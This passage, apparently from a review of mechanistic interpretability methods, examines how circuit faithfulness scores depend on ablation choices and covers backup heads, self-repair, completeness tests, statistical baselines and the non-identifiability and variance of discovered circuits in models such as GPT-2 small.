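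Oskin's results complicate two general arguments about replacement values. Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation partly by arguing that unrealistic activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That may be true on average, but Oskin's zeroed networks are a substantial exception. Bayat Makou and colleagues say resampling gives an upper bound on how well a circuit can perform alone. That makes sense when the resampled components supply useful constants, as in the compiled network. In Oskin's model, though, circuits preserved the prediction eleven times as often when the rest of the network was zeroed as when it was resampled.

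### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it picks the better of two circuits of equal size. Their faithfulness score $F$ is the negative KL divergence between the circuit's output and the intact network's, measured on 100 prompts. Their yardstick $Q$ is the percentage of answers on 100 other prompts that match the intact network's, mistakes included. On one task, Greater-Than, a circuit only has to give a valid answer. If $B$ is the better circuit by this yardstick and $W$ the worse, the score misranks the pair when

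$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(B) < F(W).$$

Equal size matters because a larger circuit usually preserves more of the behaviour, which would make some comparisons too easy.

They took published circuits and replaced some of the components, from a single one up to 75 per cent, with others from the same network. This produced many circuits of equal size without a search algorithm. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs among these altered circuits. In the Greater-Than task, the network continues a span of years with a later year. In Docstring it completes Python documentation, and in Acronym it predicts the letters of an acronym.

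| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On Greater-Than, changing only the replacement value raised the proportion of misranked pairs from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent, which is no better than choosing by coin toss. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse by the yardstick.

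The same problem occurred with circuits from real search methods. With resampling, the score misranked 13.2 per cent of circuit pairs found by a method that learns which edges to keep, 15.9 per cent of those found by edge attribution patching, 20.6 per cent by ACDC and 24.4 per cent by EAP-IG. A better search would not help in these cases, because the method had already found the better circuit but the worse one scored higher.

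Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and ablation changes those signals. A circuit may then score well because it happens to work with the changed signals.

To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs and put some of the intact network's signals back in place of the replacements, without changing either circuit. In 96 cases they found a set of signals that made the better circuit score higher, both on the prompts used for the search and on separate ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections was enough. Each group consists of all the connections outside the circuit that feed one component.

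### Is the yardstick independent of the ablation?

The weak point in this argument is that $Q$ also needs a replacement value, and Geng and colleagues chose resampling. The rise to 53.4 per cent therefore means that zeroing and resampling often rank circuits differently, and by large margins. If the researchers had measured $Q$ with zeros, they might have concluded that resampling was the unreliable method. Miller and colleagues' compiled network suggests that neither method need be wrong, because the two can require a circuit to do different tasks.

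The figures of 13.2 to 24.4 per cent have a different weakness. The score and the yardstick use different prompts and different measures. KL divergence changes with any shift in the probabilities, while the yardstick changes only when the circuit's answer does. Both the score and the yardstick use resampling, so their disagreement cannot come from a difference in replacement value.

Most of these disagreements are also small. Among the misranked pairs from search methods on the four language-model tasks, the median difference in $Q$ was 0.67 percentage points. Each circuit ran on 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, the median difference is two answers out of 300. Only 36 of the 959 pairs differed by five points or more.

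The results also depend on the metric used to score faithfulness. Under zero replacement, KL divergence misranked 19.5 per cent of the altered indirect-object circuits, while the logit difference misranked 79 per cent. On Greater-Than, the order reversed, with the logit difference misranking 25 per cent and KL divergence 53 per cent.

Geng and colleagues have better evidence from InterpBench, a collection of small, partly artificial transformers whose circuits are known, so $Q$ is not the only way to tell which circuit is better. In one of these networks, altered circuits outscored the known circuit in 72 per cent of comparisons under zero replacement, even though they matched the intact network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Under resampling, they outscored it in only 1 per cent. Zeroing is hard to defend as a way of choosing circuits in that network. The known circuit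 may score poorly because it depends on constant signals from outside it, which zeroing removes, but a researcher who relied on the score would still have picked the wrong circuit.

The restoration experiment is less conclusive than its result of 96 out of 100 makes it seem. The researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair without running matched random controls, and they did not report applying the procedure to correctly ranked pairs. If restoring signals reversed those pairs just as often, the experiment would show that rankings are easy to change, but not that the intact signals correct them. The restored signals may also carry information that the circuit could not compute alone. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a few signals from outside can determine which of two circuits gets the higher score.

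### What to state alongside a percentage

A full statement of Wang and colleagues' result might read as follows. The 26 listed heads keep 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's average logit difference between the two names, on sentences from 15 templates in both name orders. Each head runs only at its specified token positions, and all the MLP layers run normally. Every other head output is replaced by its mean over about seven sentences per template with three unrelated names. The percentage is the average logit difference with these replacements divided by the full model's average, and zero means no preference between the names.

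Each clause corresponds to a choice that could change the number. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the score that remains when every component is ablated, as Zhang and colleagues do, so the zero point of its scale depends on the value that replaces the ablated components.

The test should also match the claim. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and doing so by token position if the circuit specifies positions. Where more than one replacement value suits the question, it makes sense to report the score under each and the spread across prompts. Zhang and colleagues also recommend reporting how many prompts the network gets right and wrong, and how often the circuit gives the same answer as the network in each group. If a search produced the circuit, readers need to know which replacement value the search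 used, because a circuit selected under resampling may score zero under mean ablation.

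## Does the behaviour survive when the circuit is removed?

The reverse of a faithfulness test is to ablate all or part of the circuit and leave the rest of the network running. If the behaviour survives, the network has another way to produce it, which the explanation may have missed.

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which copy "Mary" to the output. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although losing these heads should have ruined the network's performance.

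### The backup heads

The researchers repeated path patching on the damaged network and found that other heads were now writing the name to the output. They called the eight with the most direct influence backup name movers and added them to their circuit. In the intact network, only four of these heads behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and two mostly copy "John", the wrong answer.

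*Conditional Co-Ablation*, which introduces a method for finding backup heads, measures how much they compensate when the name movers are ablated. The backups' direct contribution to the logit difference roughly triples, to 1.68, and the total logit difference falls only from 2.57 to 2.29. To check that the backups were preserving the behaviour, the researchers ablated the name movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57.

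### Completeness and minimality

The surviving behaviour led Wang and colleagues to propose a stricter test than faithfulness. With $F$ again standing for the average logit difference of the circuit $C$ or the whole network $M$, the incompleteness score for any set $K$ of components from the circuit is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|,$$

where $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without the components in $K$. If $K$ is empty, this is just the faithfulness gap. A complete circuit has a small score for every possible $K$.

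In the toy network from the first section, either detector, A or B, is enough to produce the behaviour, but the proposed circuit contains only A and the output component.

| $K$ | Circuit without $K$ | Network without $K$ | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Output component | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and output component | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the four choices of $K$ exposes the missing detector. A circuit of 26 heads allows $2^{26}$ choices, about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues had to sample. They tried each whole class of heads, 10 random sets, and 10 sets that a greedy search built one head at a time to maximize the score.

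The random sets and the whole classes of heads gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, compared with the network's original logit difference of 3.56. These sets mix heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what most of them have in common.

The simpler circuit of 13 heads, which had the better faithfulness, did worse on this test. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. Under the greedy search, however, the two circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores. Adding the backup and negative heads therefore made the explanation robust to random and whole-class removals, but not to the removals found by the greedy search.

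Wang and colleagues also wanted to exclude heads that do nothing. A circuit is minimal if, for every component $v$, there is some set $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In the toy network, take the circuit that includes both detectors. Removing A alone changes nothing, but if B is already gone, removing A lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0. A therefore earns its place, and so does B. In GPT-2 small, every head in the circuit passed with a change of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference. This is a much easier test to pass, since completeness has to hold for every $K$, while minimality needs only one suitable $K$ per head.

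### Why networks compensate

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout may have contributed to the backups in GPT-2, but compensation can arise without it.

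McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, one at a time, on 1,209 factual recall prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The researchers also report that compensation explains 92 per cent of the variance at layer 23, but this measures how predictable the response is, not how much of the loss it restores.

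The general name for this is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied it in single attention heads on ordinary text by comparing each head's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the head adds directly to the correct token's logit, excluding its effects through later components. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the head is ablated. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have repaired 0.3.

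Researchers found that, for many later attention heads in several families of models, the rest of the network compensated when the head was removed. This self-repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the network predicted the right token more strongly without the head.

Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the network calculates the logits. A head that favours the right token often writes in the same direction as other components, so ablating it makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that is left. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2 per cent. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead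 of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, and they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Rushing and Nanda call another cause anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later one to subtract 0.7. Ablating the earlier component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They traced much of this effect to small numbers of neurons, which differ between prompts. In Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined.

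The negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which lower the scores of tokens the network already favours, also work this way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when these heads no longer receive the name movers' signal, they stop attending more to "Mary" than to "John", so they no longer lower the score of "Mary" in particular.

Normalisation plays a smaller part when the backup name movers take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the backups kept about 80 per cent of the increase in their effect when normalisation's rescaling was fixed at its values from the intact run.

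### Why single ablations miss OR gates

Compensation affects search methods as well as tests, because most search methods evaluate a connection by removing it from an intact run. Chen and colleagues worked out which arrangements this kind of removal can detect. The table applies their analysis to the toy network and its two variants. It shows the logit differences before and after changing A alone. In the altered run, both detectors start at zero.

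| Arrangement | Remove A from the intact run | Restore A to the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| OR: one signal is enough | 4 → 4 | 0 → 4 |
| AND: both signals are required | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| ADDER: A adds 3 and B adds 1 | 4 → 1 | 0 → 3 |

Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B. If either one is enough to produce it (an OR gate), removing A, or "noising", has no effect because B still works. If both are needed (an AND gate), restoring only A after both have been removed, or "denoising", has no effect because B is still absent. If each adds to the output separately (an ADDER gate), both methods detect A's contribution.

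A greedy search such as ACDC keeps only one input to an OR gate, and the order in which it tests the connections determines which one. Gradient-based searches estimate each connection's effect separately and can miss both inputs.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran both kinds of search on GPT-2 small. They labelled a connection AND if only removal found it, OR if only restoration found it, and ADDER if both did. On the indirect-object task, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. We would expect this if the OR gates are real alternatives. The labels are approximate, though, because they depend on how many connections each search returns. The researchers assumed that the two searches match best when they return equal numbers.

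Removing circuits found by the combined search damaged the behaviour more than removing circuits of the same size found by the usual method. Circuits from the combined search also varied less between runs. But the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer those from the combined search.

A dormant backup is even harder to find. In an OR gate, B sends its signal on every run, so restoring that signal reveals it. A dormant backup outputs nothing while A works, so removing it from an intact run has no effect, and neither does restoring its intact output to an altered run.

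### Conditional co-ablation

To find dormant backups, one has to remove the main components first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this into a score for every other head in the network:

1. Choose the set $R$ of main components, here the three name movers.
2. Run the intact network, then ablate a candidate head $u$ and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate $R$, then ablate $u$ as well and record how the logits change between these two runs.
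4. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 3.

If $z_X$ stands for the logits after ablating the set $X$, the score is

$$\mathcal{E}(z_R - z_{R \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}).$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change by its variance across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts. The variance weights each token by its probability in the intact network, so changes to very unlikely tokens hardly count.

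Heads whose importance is the same with and without the name movers score zero, whether they are important or irrelevant. A backup scores highly because its importance grows when the name movers are removed. The researchers prove that no score based only on measurements of each head in the intact network can always tell backups from irrelevant heads. In their counterexample, a dormant backup and a useless component have the same activation, the same gradient and the same (zero) effect when ablated. Any such score must rate the two equally, although only the backup matters once the main component is removed.

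On GPT-2 small, they ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked where the eight known backups ranked. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network and 0.5 for guessing. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, the probability fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the name movers in particular.

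This success is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by looking for heads with a large influence after the same ablation. A score closer to their procedure reached 0.971. The ranking also has many false positives near the top. Its average precision, which is more sensitive to such errors, was 0.557, although the best method based on the intact network reached only 0.098.

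The researchers then used the ranking to fill the gap in a circuit that lacked the backups. They compared how much the logit difference falls in the circuit and in the whole network when the name movers are ablated:

$$D(C) = \big|\,[F(M) - F(M \setminus R)] - [F(C) - F(C \setminus R)]\,\big|.$$

| Circuit | $D(C)$ |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 |
| With the known backups | 0.30 |
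| With the top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| With the eight that matter most after removal | 0.18 |

The new method cut incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, lower than the known backups achieved. The ranking in the last row, which uses only each head's effect after the name movers are removed and doesn't subtract its effect beforehand, cut it further. But ablating the eight heads chosen this way changed the network's behaviour very differently from ablating the known backups, so low incompleteness does not show that a circuit contains the right heads. It is also a much weaker result than completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense, because it covers only one choice of $K$ and compares changes in the score instead of the scores themselves. It does not show whether the new heads would close the gap of 3.09.

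Evidence from other settings is mixed. Heads with higher scores tended to contribute more to the repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Heads chosen by the method completed a circuit better than random heads did in all eight other language models, and better than the next most typical heads of the same kind in five of them.

### Searching again after removing the circuit

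Conditional co-ablation requires a known set of main components and looks for backups head by head. Another approach is to delete the whole circuit and run the original search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) does this for a behaviour that depends on whether a noun refers to a person or a thing. A model should favour words like "engineer" after "The bridge was inspected by the" and words like "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the". The score is the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of several hundred nouns for things.

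Researchers used EAP-IG to find circuits with at least 85 per cent faithfulness in GPT-2 small and three newer models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Ablating just the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to between 0.014 and 0.056. When the researchers deleted the full circuit and searched again, the best replacement in any model scored 0.0004. When they deleted only the 20 connections, the best replacements scored between 0.016 and 0.056.

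This is good evidence against a compact, separate backup that the same search could have found. Punzo and colleagues say that it does not rule out redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that would appear with another dataset or objective. Three features of the experiment limit the conclusion further:

- The second search added little to the ablation. The best replacements after deleting the 20 connections scored almost the same as everything left in the network, so there was hardly any behaviour left to find a circuit for.
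- Two paths can share a connection. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, and deleting it could disable a second path along with the first, just as deleting the output component disables both detectors in the toy network.
- The replacement signals came from the opposite sentence. They therefore favoured nouns for things, and a backup would have had to overcome that push as well as supply the missing information.

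A fairer test for a backup would delete only the parts that two paths are unlikely to share and replace their signals with averages. Researchers can also avoid a second search by testing statistically whether the output of the network without the circuit is independent of the whole network's output.

### Whether a backup belongs in the explanation

It is unclear whether an explanation of normal behaviour should include a backup, even if a search finds one. The argument for leaving it out is that no ordinary sentence disables the three name movers, so studying the backup reveals something about the experiment but very little about how GPT-2 small completes a sentence. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can put a network into states that no input would produce, and that some self-repair may be an uninteresting result of this. McGrath and colleagues find it puzzling that a network should be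 robust to damage that never occurs in normal use.

The case for including the eight backup name movers is that they are already active before any ablation, contributing about 0.57 to the logit difference. Rushing and Nanda also observed them moving names in more general text. A head that appears to be a backup on 15 templates may play the main role on other sentences.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair is not a reaction to damage at all. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply ablating these neurons, they varied the strength $\lambda$ of their true-or-false signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the opposite signal). The contribution of a later component $r$ was close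 to a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Straight lines fitted to the later components' contributions at three strengths predicted their contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9 per cent of each component's range. If a backup switched on only after a failure, its contribution would instead stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those had a negative slope. The researchers call these 52 counterweights because they oppose the main neurons all the time, and ablation only reduces that opposition. On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

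This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for the true-or-false task. It does not show that every backup is active in normal runs, because if $\text{own}_r$ equals $-\gamma_r$, the two terms cancel at $\lambda = 1$ and the component contributes nothing until the signal weakens. Some of the components studied were inert in the intact models.

Correction is common in some networks even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers write to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written, on nearly every token. They did not find this in GPT-2, so this kind of correction cannot explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

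Whether to include a backup therefore depends partly on what the explanation is for. The backups are a minor part of a description of how GPT-2 small completes the 15 templates, but they are essential for predicting what would happen without the name movers. An explanation that omits them implies that the behaviour would largely disappear, whereas 95 per cent of the logit difference remains.

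## Is the circuit better than a random one, and is it the only one?

GPT-2 small still completes names without the heads that normally copy them, so a high faithfulness score does not prove that a circuit is responsible for a behaviour. Shi and colleagues devised three strict statistical tests that compare a circuit with an ideal one, and two looser tests that compare it with random parts of the same network.

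### Three strict tests

Each strict test assumes that the circuit is ideal. The circuit fails if the data contradict that assumption at the 5 per cent significance level.

The equivalence test compares the circuit $C$ with the whole network $M$, one input at a time. If the circuit is a good copy, each should outscore the other about equally often. With $s$ for the score on an input, the assumption is that

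$$\left|\,P\big(s(C) > s(M)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < 0.1,$$

so the circuit should win on between 40 and 60 per cent of inputs. The test counts wins and ignores their size. A circuit that falls slightly short on every sentence fails, while one that is far too high on half the sentences and far too low on the rest passes.

The independence test removes the circuit and scores the remaining network. If the circuit holds everything relevant to the task, the remaining network's score on a sentence should carry no information about the whole network's score on it. The researchers measure the dependence between the two sets of scores and compare it with the dependence after shuffling the pairs. An incomplete circuit can pass this test when scores hardly vary. The toy network from the first section has a logit difference of 4 on every sentence, and a constant is independent of everything, so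 even the circuit that omits detector B would pass.

The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. The effect of removing edge $e$ from the circuit is

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(C) - s(C \setminus e)\,\big|.$$

Shi and colleagues build inflated circuits to decide when an edge's effect is too small. They add a random path from input to output, which presumably does nothing useful, then remove one of the new edges and record the change. They repeat this thousands of times to see how large an effect a useless edge can have. An edge in the real circuit should have a larger effect than at least 90 per cent of these useless edges. The circuit fails if even one edge clearly falls below that threshold, after a correction for the number of edges tested.

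Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two come from compiled networks, whose circuits are known in advance. Another, the induction circuit, continues repeated patterns, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x's | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
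| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The indirect-object circuit's failure on independence fits the evidence of self-repair, since the rest of the network still carries information about the answer. Its failure on minimality is harder to interpret. The test removes one edge at a time, so both of the toy network's detectors would count as unnecessary. The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit may fail for the same reason. But the test also found many unnecessary edges. Removing about 20 per cent of the indirect-object circuit's edges, or about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, left faithfulness much the same.

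Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a pass means only that the data did not contradict the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not study how often a flawed circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests.

### Random circuits

A circuit that isn't ideal can still be far better than a random one. For comparison, Shi and colleagues built random circuits by joining random paths from input to output until each circuit reached a chosen size. A candidate passes the sufficiency test if it is more faithful than at least 90 per cent of these, again allowing for sampling error.

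All four circuits from trained networks passed easily. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30 per cent of their networks, and the indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits containing 90 per cent of GPT-2 small.

A simple calculation makes the last result less surprising. Suppose a behaviour needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge of the network with probability 0.9. It will keep all 50 only 0.5 per cent of the time, so a random circuit can contain most of the network's edges and still fail to produce the behaviour. Outperforming a random circuit shows that the candidate contains edges that matter, but a second circuit built from other edges might do so too.

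The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the candidate circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing each of the four candidates did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits were drawn from the whole network, removing the docstring circuit was no longer clearly more damaging.

In this test, when Shi and colleagues replaced signals with those from an altered sentence, removing the indirect-object or Greater-Than circuit oddly did more damage than removing every edge in the network. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly when the replacement signals come from altered sentences.

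### Random networks

A search method might find an equally convincing circuit in any network, and comparing a circuit with other parts of the same network cannot rule this out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

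The paper gives a similar example from language models. A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a randomly initialised BERT predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive. The review's words already contain that information, and random layers do not destroy it. Decoding sentiment from a trained network is therefore poor evidence that training taught the network to compute it.

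If a circuit in the trained network scores higher than the circuits found in all $B$ randomised networks in the baseline, the $p$-value is $1/(B+1)$, the smallest possible, so 20 randomised networks are enough to get below 0.05. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, or use a partly trained copy of the network, to find out which part of the network or stage of training a result depends on.

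If the search routinely finds small circuits that faithfully reproduce the outputs of random networks, finding one in a trained network is no evidence that training produced a compact mechanism. The circuits found in random networks are not false discoveries about those networks, since even a random network computes its outputs somehow.

### Eighty-five perfect circuits

A circuit could do better than random circuits in every comparison and still be one of many that do. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence can in principle narrow it down to one value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria for a circuit make an explanation identifiable, using networks small enough to try every possibility.

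The researchers' main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values match the neurons' activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two ways to compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while the other checks whether only the first or only the second is 1. Both fitted the network's internal activity perfectly, in 159 different placements in total.

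The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because this left the network with less spare capacity.

These counts overstate the number of competing explanations. Adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, and the 85 may include many circuits that differ only in this way. XOR also has only four input combinations, apart from some added noise, so an explanation has little behaviour to account for. Even so, choosing the smallest circuit left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

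Exhaustive search is impossible in larger networks, but a search of the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

### How much circuits vary from run to run

In a language model, the practical sign of this problem is that the same search returns different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how different they are with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

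$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.5 share two-thirds of their edges. The researchers ran EAP-IG, the gradient-based search described earlier, on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The table gives averages over models and tasks. The error is the proportion of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the network's.

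| What changes between runs | Overlap | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Examples redrawn from one data set, with repeats | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| A new data set of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

They suggest, tentatively, that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn data sets.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. In one of the Llama models, overlap with a reference circuit fell as low as 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on indirect objects. But these circuits were tiny, and an overlap of 0.071 means that a circuit of six edges and one of nine shared a single edge. The indirect-object circuits in this comparison also gave a different answer from the network on at least 69 per cent of inputs. When circuits don't reproduce the behaviour, differences between them show that the search is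 unreliable at that size, but not that the behaviour has several good explanations.

The same study separates instability, which better methods or more data might reduce, from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. Some of the instability comes from the behaviour itself. Even when the researchers measured each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, it typically varied between sentences by about half its average size. When they used edge attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate that takes less compute, the variation often exceeded the average.

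Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the part that comes from estimation. EAP-IG multiplies a signal's total change by an average slope. Their method moves the input in steps from the altered sentence to the original and multiplies the signal's change in each step by the slope at that step:

$$\sum_{k} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big),$$

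where $a^k$ is the signal at step $k$ and $M(x^k)$ is the score. Suppose the signal rises by 3 while the slope is 1, then by 1 while the slope is 5. The score changes by 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8, which is what the new formula gives. EAP-IG gives 4 × 3 = 12. Across four models and three tasks, circuits from the new method overlapped at least about as much as those from EAP-IG when the researchers drew new samples, and often more.

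### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. To find out how often this happens, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten filler words and then the first five words again. The network should continue with the target.

The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. Each circuit outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size, but this is a weak test because the random edges did not have to form a connected path. Better evidence is that removing the circuits reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at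 most 0.44 per cent in the other six.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also consistently bigger. A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the network uses different mechanisms for rare and common words.

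Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on words from other bands and found little sign of specialisation. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 88 per cent on a circuit's own band and 86 per cent on the others. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. The researchers call this phantom specialisation, meaning that the circuits differ in structure but, as far as the tests show, not in what they compute.

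They also started with the edges common to all five conditions and added edges they classed as specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. In all five models, the gains equal the whole difference in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuit, which suggests that many of the added edges were shared by several bands. If so, the experiment confirms that whole circuits transfer, but provides less evidence about the edges unique to one band.

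The transfer was also imperfect. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92 per cent on more common words, while circuits for more common words scored only 72 per cent on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the gap mostly reversed. Circuits for that task also transferred well between frequency bands.

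A negative result like this is convincing only if the method could have found a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and using a memorised table after another. In six of these networks, direct ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated runs on the same rule, and the components specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

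### Counting edges or components

Whether a circuit seems complete also depends on which connections the experimenter keeps. Edge-level scoring keeps only the connections the search selected, while source-level scoring keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection. If a search selects one of a head's 200 outgoing connections, source-level scoring keeps all 200.

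Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all five conditions at both the source level and the edge level. Source-level accuracy was higher in every model, by 22 percentage points in the smallest and 85 in the largest. Source-level scoring puts back edges that the search left out, so a set of edges that fails almost completely alone can look nearly perfect. The team concludes that researchers should use edge-level scores to compare circuits.

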